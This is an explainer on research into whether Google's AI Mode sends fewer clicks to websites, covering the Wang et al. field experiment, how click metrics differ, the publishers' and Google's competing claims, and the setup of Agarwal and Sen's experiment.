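# Research on whether Google AI Mode sends fewer clicks to websites

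## What AI Mode is and how Google sends visitors to websites

Google AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search that replaces the usual list of results with an AI-written answer containing links to websites. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026), published in September 2026 by the trade publication Search Engine Journal, reports on a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found that AI Mode sends fewer clicks to websites and gives people a poor experience. The description fits a field experiment (a study that randomly assigns people to different conditions during their normal activity) that Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published on 18 August 2026. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) reports that the experiment had 1,100 participants and that AI Mode lowered the share of searches leading to an outside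 website by 18.8 percentage points.

### How a search becomes a visit and a visit becomes income

Google's software reads public web pages in advance and stores them in an index. When someone types a query, ranking systems pick pages from the index and put them in order. The results page shows links to these pages, usually with a short extract under each, alongside advertisements and other features such as rows of images. A website gains a visitor only when the user clicks its link. An organic click is a click on an unpaid link to an outside website, and a site's referral traffic from Google is the visits it receives from organic clicks. "Publisher" here means any outside website that supplies content to search, such as a newspaper or a recipe blog.

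Most publishers make money from visits by showing advertisements. Advertisers pay according to how often people see or click the advertisements, so fewer visits bring in less money. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe advertising as the dominant revenue model for digital publishers and report display advertisements on at least 50.6% of the pages that Google's AI-written summaries cited.

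Other sites sell subscriptions or goods, and hope that some of the people who arrive from Google will eventually subscribe or buy. In its guide for website owners, Google names subscriptions and purchases as possible results of a visit from its AI features. For these sites, one visitor can be worth far more than another. A subscription business may lose many casual readers without losing much income, while a site that relies on advertising loses income roughly in proportion to the visits it loses. One news executive told Digiday's *Media Briefing* in May 2025 that their company was paying more attention to how many readers became subscribers than to raw traffic.

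A long fall in search traffic can lead to layoffs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's traffic from organic search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. AI Mode cannot explain that fall, because Google had not yet opened it to the general public. The case still shows how much a publisher can depend on Google's page design, whatever caused a particular decline.

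### How AI Mode answers a query

When a user asks AI Mode a question, the model generates a set of related searches and runs them all at the same time, a step Google calls query fan-out. In the example from Google's guide, a user asks how to fix a lawn that is full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to keep weeds from coming back. Reid (2025), Google's head of Search, argued in *AI in Search*, the announcement of AI Mode's US launch, that this technique lets Google look deeper into the web than a traditional search does. Reid also announced Deep Search, a more thorough variant that can issue hundreds of searches for a single question.

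Google's ranking systems then retrieve pages for these searches from the Search index, which also supplies the ordinary results page. A model from Gemini, Google's family of large language models, uses the retrieved pages to write one answer, which appears with links to supporting pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It should make the answer more accurate and more up to date, because the model draws on the retrieved pages as well as what it learned in training.

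Google says on its help page for AI Mode that the system may misread a web page or miss its context. If confidence in the quality of an AI answer is too low, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead.

After reading the answer, the user can type a follow-up question, which AI Mode answers using the earlier exchange as context. One visit to AI Mode can therefore contain several answers, each with its own links. The user may click a link in any of them, or may get what they need from the answer without visiting a website.

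Google's guide describes the links in AI Mode as prominent, but publishing executives told Digiday at the time of the US launch that the links were less visible than those on the traditional results page. Raptive, a company that manages advertising for independent websites, said that in its tests AI Mode had produced full recipes from food bloggers' sites without clear links to them. Raptive has an interest in the matter, and it ran its tests in the first weeks after AI Mode's launch. Google has changed the product many times since.

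The model behind AI Mode has also changed, so two studies a few months apart may well have tested different models. AI Mode ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.5 at its US launch in May 2025. A year later, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default everywhere. In November 2026, according to *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026), Google stopped showing the model's name at the top of the AI Mode page and gave Pro subscribers access to Gemini 4 Carbon, previously reserved for the more expensive Ultra plan.

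### How an AI Overview differs

Google added AI Overviews to Search a year before AI Mode. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary on the ordinary results page, usually above the links. Google's *AI features and your website* describes it as a quick way to get the gist of a complicated topic and a starting point for exploring links. It uses similar technology to AI Mode, in which a Gemini model writes from retrieved pages and cites them.

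Unlike an AI Overview, an AI Mode answer has no list of results below it. A user who finds an AI Overview thin, or ignores it, can scroll down and click a result as before. In AI Mode, a website that is not linked in the answer does not appear further down the page. 9to5Google's *Google expands AI Mode to all with Gmail integration* (2025) described AI Mode as a dedicated interface where people deal almost exclusively with AI.

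People also reach the two features in different ways. Google inserts an AI Overview when its systems calculate that it would add something, and most queries do not get one. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from a US location in March and April 2026 and received an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Users normally choose AI Mode themselves, and nearly every query there gets an AI answer.

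This choice complicates comparisons of click counts. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that queries in AI Mode are two to three times as long as traditional ones, according to Digiday. If people take their longer and harder questions to AI Mode, the questions as well as the page account for any difference in clicks between AI Mode and ordinary Search. Random assignment, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, can avoid this problem. Figures for AI Overviews also cannot be used for AI Mode, because the surroundings and the audience are different.

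The boundary between AI Overviews and AI Mode has become less sharp, and a user can now start a search on the ordinary results page and end up in AI Mode without intending to. Since May 2026, users worldwide who ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview have been moved into an AI Mode conversation. In late August, Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that some overviews on desktop were appearing fully expanded, with the follow-up box already in view.

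### Launch, spread and access

Google opened AI Mode in March 2025 to volunteers in Search Labs, its programme for testing experimental features. On 20 May 2025 it announced that everyone in the United States would get AI Mode without signing up. Reid wrote that the rollout was starting that day, but Search Engine Land's *Google expands AI Mode beyond English* dates the start to mid-June. Studies that compare traffic before and after the launch therefore have no clear starting date.

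Volunteers in India got access to AI Mode on 24 June 2025, and all users there got it some weeks later. Britain followed on 28 July, according to a submission by the Professional Publishers Association, a trade body, reported by Digiday. On 21 August, Stein (2025), in *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*, announced an expansion that brought the total to 180 countries and territories. On 7 October, Budaraju (2025), in *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*, announced more than 35 new languages and more than 40 new countries and territories, many of them in Europe, bringing the total to over 200 countries and territories. By May 2026, according to Google, more than a billion people were using AI Mode each month.

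Users can reach AI Mode at its own web address, through the Google phone app, or by typing a question on Google's homepage and choosing AI Mode. Some users can also open it from within Chrome. On 19 November 2026, Google announced a new desktop homepage that drops the "Google Search" button and adds a sidebar of the user's recent AI searches. Mehta (2026), in *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button*, points out that pressing Enter still brings up the ordinary results page unless the user picks AI Mode. About a week after the announcement, the homepage's AI Mode button became a switch between the two interfaces, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*.

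Google has also tested removing routes into AI Mode. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* that Google was testing a results page earlier in November without the AI Mode tab or the follow-up box in AI Overviews. How many people reach AI Mode depends partly on these features, and Google was still changing them at the end of 2026.

### How to count clicks

Researchers, publishers and Google count clicks in different ways, and much of the disagreement about AI Mode is hard to follow without knowing which count someone is using. In a hypothetical set of 100 searches on the ordinary results page, 60 lead the user to no outside website, 30 lead to one, and 10 lead to three. That makes 40 searches with at least one click, and 60 clicks in total.

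The click-through rate is the share of searches that lead to a click on an outside website, here 40%. The other 60% are zero-click searches, which end without a visit to an outside website. Clicks per search is the average number of outside clicks, here 60 clicks divided by 100 searches, or 0.6. Now suppose Google changes the page and the 10 users who used to open three websites open none, while everyone else behaves as before.

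| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 40% | 30% | down 10 percentage points, a relative fall of 25% |
| Zero-click searches | 60% | 70% | up 10 percentage points, a relative rise of about 17% |
| Clicks per search | 0.6 | 0.3 | down 50% |

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 40% to 30% is 10 points, or a quarter of the original rate. An honest headline about the same change in behaviour could use 10, 17, 25 or 50. The 50 best describes the effect on the websites, since they have lost half their visits.

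Across Google as a whole, as many as 68% of US searches in the first four months of 2026 were zero-click, meaning they ended without a click to a public website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review. A zero-click search can still satisfy the user, which researchers call good abandonment. For example, someone who sees tomorrow's weather on the results page has no reason to go further, though the weather site receives no visitor.

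The click-through rate also depends on whether queries or conversations are counted. Search Console, the free tool in which Google shows website owners their own search data, counts a follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query, according to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*. If someone asks a question, follows it up three times and then opens one website, the click-through rate is 25% across the four queries but 100% for the conversation as a whole.

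Search Console defines "click-through rate" differently, as a site's clicks divided by its impressions, the number of times a link to the site appeared. This gives a rate per link shown, not per search. If each of the 100 searches in the example showed links to ten different sites, the 60 clicks would be 6% of 1,000 impressions. Doubling the number of sites on the page would halve that rate to 3%, even if users clicked as often as before.

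Rates of this kind began to circulate around the start of December 2026, when Google added clicks from its AI features to Search Console. In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Schwartz (2026) collected figures from about ten sites and found about 250,000 clicks on 165 million impressions, an average of 0.15%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, but one site supplied 92.8% of the impressions, so the average mostly reflects that site. On Schwartz's own site, the rate was 0.7% for the AI features and 0.4% for Google Search as a whole. The figures combine AI Mode with AI Overviews. They are also counted per link, not per search, so they cannot confirm or contradict the 18.8-point fall in the experiment.

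## The experiment that found fewer clicks and lower satisfaction

The 18.8-point fall comes from *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, which Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa published on 18 August 2026. They studied how Google's AI features affect how people search, what they think of the results and publishers' traffic. Four days later, Lazuk, a search marketing consultant, published a summary of the paper with long quotations.

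The researchers tested two opposing views of these features. Many publishers think people read AI answers instead of visiting their websites, in which case removing the AI features should raise clicks. Google says the features complement websites by leading people to search more or visit more sites. If that is right, people who have AI Mode should search more often, ask new kinds of questions or click on more links.

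### Matching the headline to the study

Montti's article in Search Engine Journal appeared on 21 September 2026, about a month after the paper. Its one-line summary mentions a study of more than 1,000 users, which could be either of two experiments. In the other, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen followed 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, their main finding was that AI Overviews take clicks from publishers without improving the search experience. They treated their AI Mode results as exploratory because more people had dropped out of that group.

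Montti's September article is almost certainly about the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Its headline describes fewer clicks and a poor experience in AI Mode, and Wang and colleagues found both. Search Engine Journal had also already covered an updated experiment on AI Overviews, apparently Agarwal and Sen's, on 1 July in Southern's (2026) *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

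### How the experiment worked

The 1,100 participants searched Google for whatever they needed during their everyday browsing. In laboratory studies, researchers usually assign the questions, and people may put less effort into questions that do not matter to them.

The experiment compared three versions of Google. One group kept ordinary Google, including its AI Overviews. A second group used Google without AI Overviews or AI Mode. The third group had only AI Mode. *Studie* (Dobler, 2026), an article on the German trade site Dr. Web, says the AI Mode-only period lasted one week.

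The study's main strength is that the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, which spreads differences in their habits and questions evenly across the groups, apart from chance. All three groups also searched during the same period, so a big news story or a change to Google's ranking systems would affect them all. A study that compares traffic before and after a launch doesn't control for differences between users or for outside events in these ways.

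Chance can still produce a difference between groups, but a large difference is less likely when the groups are large. Splitting 1,100 people evenly into three groups would put about 367 in each. If the researchers calculated a click-through rate for each person and compared the group averages, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be at most about 7 percentage points, however widely people varied. The falls and rises in click-through that Wang and colleagues report are larger than that. This estimate is rough, and the margin could be wider if people left the study or if heavy users counted for more in the average.

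Wang and colleagues also preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans before they had the results. Readers can therefore check which comparisons they planned and which they added later. This matters in an experiment with so many outcomes. If a researcher tested twelve unrelated outcomes and the AI features affected none of them, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

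### Clicks to websites

The share of searches that led to an outside website was 18.8 percentage points lower in the AI Mode group than on ordinary Google, and 8.8 points higher in the group without AI features. Both results fit the publishers' view that AI answers replace visits.

The group with ordinary Google still saw AI Overviews, so the 18.8-point loss comes from replacing the current results page with AI Mode. Compared with Google without AI features, the loss is 27.6 points, the sum of the two figures.

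The effect on a publisher depends on how often people clicked to begin with. Lazuk's list of findings gives the changes in points but not the starting rate. The table shows what those two changes would amount to at four hypothetical starting rates.

| Click-through rate on ordinary Google | With AI Mode only | Relative fall | With AI features removed | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.2% | 63% | 38.8% | 29% |
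| 40% | 21.2% | 47% | 48.8% | 22% |
| 50% | 31.2% | 38% | 58.8% | 18% |
| 60% | 41.2% | 31% | 68.8% | 15% |

SparkToro estimates that as many as 68% of US searches end without a click, which would leave about 32% that end with one. If the participants started at that rate, AI Mode would cut the number of searches that lead to a website by nearly three-fifths. The participants may have clicked more often than the people in SparkToro's data, which would make the relative loss smaller.

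The experiment also found that an AI Overview cuts clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where it appears, a finding for which Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites both Wang and colleagues and Agarwal and Sen. The 8.8-point gain from removing the AI features is consistent with this because it is an average over all searches, including the many that never had an AI Overview.

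A hypothetical case shows how both figures can be right. According to Liu, about 40% of US searches had an AI Overview in mid-2026. Suppose 55% of those searches would lead to a click without the overview. A 40% cut would lower that rate by 22 points, to 33%. Since only 40% of searches are affected, the average loss across all searches would be 8.8 points. The 40% figure applies only to AI Overviews, not to AI Mode.

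AI Mode also reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, but it relies on some readers becoming donors or editors. Reddit needs people to write the posts that later appear in search results. However, a study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Liu, found that activity rose in the Reddit communities that AI Overviews could cite because of that feature. This does not conflict with the fall in clicks from AI Mode, since the study looked at a different feature and measured activity on Reddit.

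### How people searched

People in the AI Mode group had fewer search sessions, meaning runs of searches in one sitting. Their sessions lasted longer but did not include more searches, so the group probably made fewer Google searches in total. They also had a lower chance of clicking on each search.

Lazuk concludes that AI search keeps more of people's attention inside Google. Sessions were longer, but there were fewer of them, so total time on Google may not have increased. If sessions became 25% longer and 20% less frequent, for example, the total would not change. Longer sessions are also hard to interpret, since someone may spend more time in AI Mode because the answer is interesting or because they are struggling to find a link.

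AI Mode did not lead people to phrase more of their searches as questions. Google has observed that queries in AI Mode are two to three times as long as traditional ones, and the experiment suggests that at least part of this difference arises because people choose AI Mode for searches that need longer queries. The evidence is indirect, because a query can be long without being a question, and a week may be too short for people to change how they search.

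Use of rival search engines was 11.2 percentage points higher in the AI Mode group. The researchers counted Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, but not chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who used a rival may also have kept using Google, so the figure doesn't show how many people gave up Google.

The move to rivals may explain part of the fall in click-through rate. For example, someone who wants to reach their bank's website might find AI Mode awkward for this and use Bing instead. That search would almost certainly have led to a click on ordinary Google, but now it is missing from the Google data. Losing such searches would lower AI Mode's click-through rate even if nobody behaved differently on the remaining ones.

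Random assignment does not remove this effect, because it makes the groups of people alike but still lets them choose their searches. Giving people only AI Mode did cause the 18.8-point difference, but that figure may overstate how much AI Mode would lower the chance of a click on an identical search. Publishers would also recover some of the lost visits through rival search engines.

### What users thought of AI Mode

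People in the AI Mode group gave lower ratings for satisfaction and for how useful, relevant and personal the search results seemed. They also reported less trust in the information they found on Google and less agency, meaning the feeling that they could control a search, judge the sources and reach the information they wanted.

Participants' complaints help to explain these ratings. They said that AI Mode showed too few sources or too little variety, and that it was hard to get to a particular website. On the ordinary results page, someone who knows which site they want can usually click on it straight away. In AI Mode, they may have to read through an answer to find the link, and the answer may not include it.

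The satisfaction ratings help show whether the lost clicks hurt users as well as publishers. Satisfaction fell, so good abandonment cannot explain all the lost clicks. If it explained nearly all of them, satisfaction should have stayed level or risen, because people would have gotten the same information with less effort. It may still explain many of them, because average satisfaction can fall when some searches go badly and the rest go well.

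Lower trust does not show that AI Mode's answers were less accurate. People may doubt a correct answer because they cannot see where it came from, or believe a wrong one that looks well sourced. The people who gave these ratings also had no ordinary results page to fall back on, which may explain some of their dissatisfaction.

Attrition, when people leave a study early, can distort these ratings. The people who most dislike AI Mode have the strongest reason to leave. If they do, those who remain like it more than the original group did, and the study makes AI Mode look better than it should. Agarwal and Sen's trouble with their own AI Mode group shows that attrition is a real risk in experiments that change people's search page.

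### How well the headline fits

The first half of Montti's headline, that AI Mode sends fewer clicks, accurately describes the main result. A smaller share of searches led to a website, and because search sessions also fell, extra searches are unlikely to have made up the difference within the experiment.

The second half, that AI Mode is "a poor user experience", goes further than the evidence. The experiment found only that people rated AI Mode lower than ordinary Google. If they gave ordinary Google 4.5 out of 5 and AI Mode 4.0, AI Mode would be worse, but few people would call 4.0 poor. The paper's abstract says that the AI Mode-only version "erodes user experience", which means only that the experience got worse. The article's summary, that people dislike Google's AI search, also goes further than the evidence.

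The summary's figure of more than 1,000 users is correct for the whole study, but only one of the three groups was restricted to AI Mode. If the groups were equal in size, the findings about AI Mode would be based on about 367 people, compared with a similar number who used ordinary Google.

Montti also asks in the summary whether Google is lying about AI search, but the experiment cannot answer that question. According to Wang and colleagues, Google claims that its AI features have kept overall referral traffic steady. That claim covers all of Google's users, who can switch between AI Mode and the ordinary results page. The experiment measured a small group over a week in which they could search Google only through AI Mode.

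## What publishers and Google each claim

Publishers and Google were arguing about AI answers in Search well before the 2026 experiments. Most of the figures either side cites are about AI Overviews or Google Search as a whole, not AI Mode.

### The publishers' case

Publishers let Google copy their pages into its index because Google sent them readers in return. They complain that Google now uses the same pages to write AI answers, and that these answers substitute for visits because a reader who has the answer no longer needs the page.

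The News/Media Alliance, which represents almost 2,000 US publishers according to heise online's *Google's AI search*, warned that AI Overviews could be "catastrophic" for traffic. When AI Mode arrived, publishers called it the "definition of theft", according to 9to5Google's *AI Overviews lead to fewer clicked links*.

British publishers submitted evidence to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* describes the submission from the Professional Publishers Association, whose members include Condé Nast, Future and Hearst Magazines. The association said click-through rates for many of its members' brands had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year, even where their pages kept the same position in the search results.

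The association cited a lifestyle publisher's article on how to get rid of a common insect. The article stayed on the first page of results, and Google showed the link about as often as before, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year. A car publisher lost 25% of the traffic to its top-ranked articles while its visibility in search rose by 7%.

These examples support the publishers' case better than a fall in traffic alone would. A site can lose visits for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a lower ranking or less public interest in its subject. Steady rankings and impressions make both explanations less likely. They don't rule out other changes to the results page, such as more advertisements, and a trade body has a strong incentive to submit its worst cases.

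DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro, gave the CMA an even larger figure. It said its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 and blamed AI Overviews, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That was the largest fall, so the typical one was smaller.

None of these numbers measures the effect of AI Mode, which had launched in Britain only weeks before the association announced its submission. DMG Media blamed AI Overviews. Publishers' case against AI Mode was at first a prediction that if a summary above the links reduces visits this much, a page without the usual links should reduce them more.

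Publishers argue that losing visits reduces their income and, in turn, how much they can publish. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic", a phrase quoted in UCLA Anderson Review. With fewer people to report news or test products, publishers produce fewer new pages for readers and for Google's AI answers.

Agarwal and Sen, who ran the other large experiment of 2026, make a version of this argument in ProMarket. They say AI answers can replace visits to outside sources that "help sustain the information ecosystem". Their experiment supports the claim that AI answers reduce visits, but it did not measure whether publishers then produced less.

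### Whether publishers could refuse

Publishers also say they never had a real choice about appearing in Google's AI features. Google uses the same crawler, the program that collects web pages, for both its ordinary search results and its AI features. In 2025, a site that blocked the crawler to stay out of AI Overviews would also have disappeared from Google Search. Google has 93% of the UK search market, according to the Professional Publishers Association, so few sites could do without its traffic.

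Google replied that sites already had two other controls. One, Google-Extended, lets a site stop Google from using its pages to train and ground the models in the Gemini app and in a product for developers. It does not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, so it did not resolve the complaint.

The other control limits the snippet, or extract, that Google may display from a page. A Google spokesperson told Digiday that using this control does not remove a site from Search. That is true, but the control also shortens or removes the snippet under the site's ordinary link, which gives people less reason to click.

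The complaint weakened in June 2026, when Google started testing a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves it in the ordinary results. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises that using the switch will not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in Search. At the end of August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that Google was extending the switch to site owners worldwide.

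Publishers can therefore opt out now, but Google can still write an answer from competing sites instead of showing the old results page, and a publisher that opted out gets no link in that answer. A recipe site would gain little by opting out if a hundred others stayed in.

### Google's case

Google published its fullest answer, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), on 6 August 2025. Reid wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that people were happier with Search and were searching more than ever.

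Reid argued that AI answers should complement websites rather than replace them, because they give websites more chances to attract a click. She said that people who get good answers ask more questions, including long ones they would once have thought too complicated for a search engine, and that results pages with AI Overviews show more links than before.

Reid said "it's not the web or AI — it's both", but accepted that some answers replace visits. Someone who asks when the next full moon is may read the date and not click a link. Google's older information boxes and sports scores had the same effect, so in this view AI Overviews continue an existing practice. Reid said people who want to study a subject or buy something still click.

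Both sides therefore agree that AI answers replace some visits. They disagree about how many, and about whether extra searches make up for the lost visits. Publishers usually consider a single search and ask whether the reader would have clicked without the AI answer. Google considers all activity on Search over a year, so it also counts visits from searches people would not otherwise have made.

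Google has a good explanation for why many publishers could lose traffic while the total holds steady. According to Reid, people increasingly choose forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, so some sites gain what others lose. A survey of established publishers would miss those gains. Digital Content Next, a US trade body, found a median fall of 10% in Google referrals among 19 of its members in May and June 2025. Its chief executive, Jason Kint, called the data the "ground truth", but the data don't cover Reddit or YouTube.

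Some of the losses also have causes other than AI. Reid complained in the August post that critics had counted falls that began before Google added AI to Search. For example, about two of the three years covered by Business Insider's 55% loss came before AI Overviews. In June 2026, Reid told the AI Inside podcast that publishers sometimes lose traffic because they put up a paywall, PPC Land reported.

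Reid argued in the same interview that AI search could help small and specialist publishers. A short keyword search brings up the same well-known sites for everyone, while a longer question about a person's situation can lead to a local reporter or a reviewer of eco-friendly products. Google also lets users mark sites as preferred sources, and says they are twice as likely to click a link with that label. Part of that difference must be because users chose sites they already liked.

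Google's best evidence for AI Mode itself is that people keep using it. Queries more than doubled every quarter in its first year, growing at least sixteenfold over four quarters. In a survey that Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies shared in 2025, 66% of respondents found AI Mode more helpful than traditional Search. The growth in use is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks, because Google was adding countries and new ways to reach AI Mode during the same period.

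Reid has proposed a stricter test of whether users benefit. In an April 2026 interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said Google looks at whether people come to Search more often, as well as how much they search once there. Wang and colleagues found fewer search sessions in their AI Mode group, although people in that group, unlike Google's usual users, could not switch to ordinary Google.

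### Quality clicks and bounce clicks

Google also says the visits it now sends are better. In the August post, Reid defined quality clicks as "those where users don't quickly click back" and wrote that Google was sending slightly more of them than a year before. The idea is that someone who stays on a page is probably interested in it. Reid did not say how many seconds count as "quickly".

A bounce click is a visit that ends almost at once with a return to Google. Reid argues that AI Overviews mainly remove these clicks, because a person who wants one fact can read it in the overview, while someone who wants to spend five minutes with an article will still open it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* traces the argument from the August post through a Wall Street Journal interview in October 2025 to the Odd Lots interview. Reid repeated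 it in June 2026, using a ten-minute article as the example.

People return quickly to the search results either because they found the fact they wanted within seconds or because they saw at once that they had opened the wrong page. Reid has mentioned both reasons. When an AI Overview saves someone from opening the wrong page, the user benefits and the publisher loses little. But when it supplies the fact, a useful page loses a visit, and that page may have been the source of the fact.

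The bounce-click argument also has to be consistent with Google's claim about total clicks. Under Reid's definition, every click is either a quality click or a bounce click, so the two must add up to the total. The table starts with a hypothetical 100 clicks from Google, 60 quality clicks and 40 bounces, and shows three ways those numbers could change.

| | Quality clicks | Bounce clicks | Total |
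|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total unchanged, quality clicks slightly up | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Total slightly down, quality clicks slightly up | 62 | 33 | 95 |
| Bounce clicks halved, quality clicks slightly up | 62 | 20 | 82 |

If total clicks are stable and quality clicks have risen only slightly, bounce clicks can have fallen only slightly across Search. A large loss of bounce clicks would lower the total, as in the last row. All of Google's claims can still be true if AI Overviews remove many bounce clicks from the searches where they appear and extra searches add bounce clicks elsewhere. But a loss of bounce clicks cannot explain a large fall in total traffic if, as Google says, no such fall has happened.

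Reid has made this argument about AI Overviews, and it may not apply to AI Mode. In AI Mode, some visits were lost because people could not easily reach a particular website, and some of those visits could have been long.

### Google's replies to outside research

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center published a study of 900 US adults' web browsing. The participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. Google replied that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent Search traffic. Google also said it had not seen significant drops in total web traffic.

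The objection has some merit because AI Overviews appear far more often on questions than on other searches, and many people who ask a question want only a short answer. They might have clicked less than other users even without an overview.

The 2026 experiments are much less open to that objection because they used random assignment. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment refutes Google's main defence. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and wants regulators to act on the result. Radsch also points out that Judge Amit Mehta refused to order an opt-out for publishers in the US search monopoly case in September 2025, noting that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher".

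Google does not appear to have replied publicly to either experiment, but its executives have repeated the broader claim. Nick Fox, the senior vice president whose division includes Search, told the BBC that "the web is thriving". In July 2026 he gave the first click figure for AI features alone, saying that Google was "now sending billions of clicks to websites every week" through them. In the same statement, reproduced in TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*, he repeated that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day.

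Those two figures leave AI features' share of clicks uncertain. If AI features send two billion clicks a week and Search sends two billion a day, AI features account for one click in seven. If Search sends ten billion a day, they account for one in 35. Neither figure shows how many visits from AI features would have happened anyway through an ordinary link. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, notes that outsiders can't check either number.

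### What data Google has published

Google has gradually given website owners more information about their own sites. In August 2025, Search Console combined clicks from AI features with all other clicks, and Search Engine Roundtable complained that there was no way to separate them. In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* announced new reports. These showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date, but did not include clicks.

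*Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google added click data for these features to Search Console on 1 December 2026. Google also made a new claim that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Because each site counts once whatever its size, this could be true even if most of the traffic went to sites that did worse in AI features.

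The first outside checks gave mixed results. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, found that most websites in his sample had a lower rate in AI features than overall, though he warned that the sample did not represent the web. Schwartz polled search marketers and got answers closer to Google's claim. Only somewhat more of them reported a lower rate in AI features than a higher one.

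It is also unclear what counts as an AI click. Some AI Overviews contain a Top Stories box, a row of news headlines that Google has long shown on ordinary results pages. Wilson-Beales points out that Google does not say in its help pages whether the AI report includes clicks on those headlines. If it does, a news site could seem to do well from AI answers when readers had clicked Top Stories headlines instead.

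The larger gap in the reports is that they cannot measure how many visits AI features replaced. A site might get 1,000 clicks from AI features in a month, but its owner cannot tell whether the ordinary results page would have brought 500 or 3,000. Only an experiment or a similar comparison can show that.

Google could settle much of the dispute from its own records. It has not published the total number of clicks it sends over time, the share that are quality clicks, or separate click figures for AI Mode and AI Overviews. *The bounce-click defence is a measurement story, and Google is losing it*, a search consultant's commentary, suggests that Google publish how long visitors stay on websites after different kinds of results page. Researchers could use those figures to test the bounce-click argument, but only Google could confirm them.

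### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Publishers and Google can both be right about clicks, since total clicks equal the number of searches multiplied by the clicks per search. If people search 10% more and total clicks stay the same, clicks per search fall by about 9%. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* argued soon after Reid's post that stable clicks and record numbers of searches imply a falling click-through rate.

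Four factual questions divide the two sides.

| Question | Publishers | Google |
|---|---|---|
| How far do AI answers reduce clicks per search? | Sharply, because readers stop at the answer | Mainly on searches for quick facts |
| Has total traffic from Google to websites fallen? | Yes, judging by their own referrals | No, although traffic has moved between sites |
| Are the remaining visits worth more? | Google has not shown that they are | Yes, because fewer visitors leave at once |
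| Do users benefit? | No, and they cite Agarwal and Sen's experiment | Yes, because people search more and are happier |

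## How many clicks AI Mode removes per search

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the year's other large experiment, an independent check on the fall in clicks that Wang and colleagues measured. The experiment also compared ordinary Google with a version without AI Overviews and with AI Mode. Some figures differ slightly between the April draft and the June revision. Agarwal and Sen designed the experiment mainly to study AI Overviews, so its evidence is much stronger for AI Overviews than for AI Mode.

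### How Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment

Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a Chrome extension that checked their previous 20 days of browsing. To qualify, they had to have visited Google at least 10 times, opened at least 25 different websites and browsed on at least 10 days during that time.

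According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 remained after exclusions. 1,574 people did not meet the criteria, 447 did not finish the survey or install the extension, and 581 failed the check of their browsing history. The researchers excluded another 43, including 19 who worked as raters of Google's search results. Those who remained were all fairly active desktop computer users, so the results may not apply to people who search on phones.

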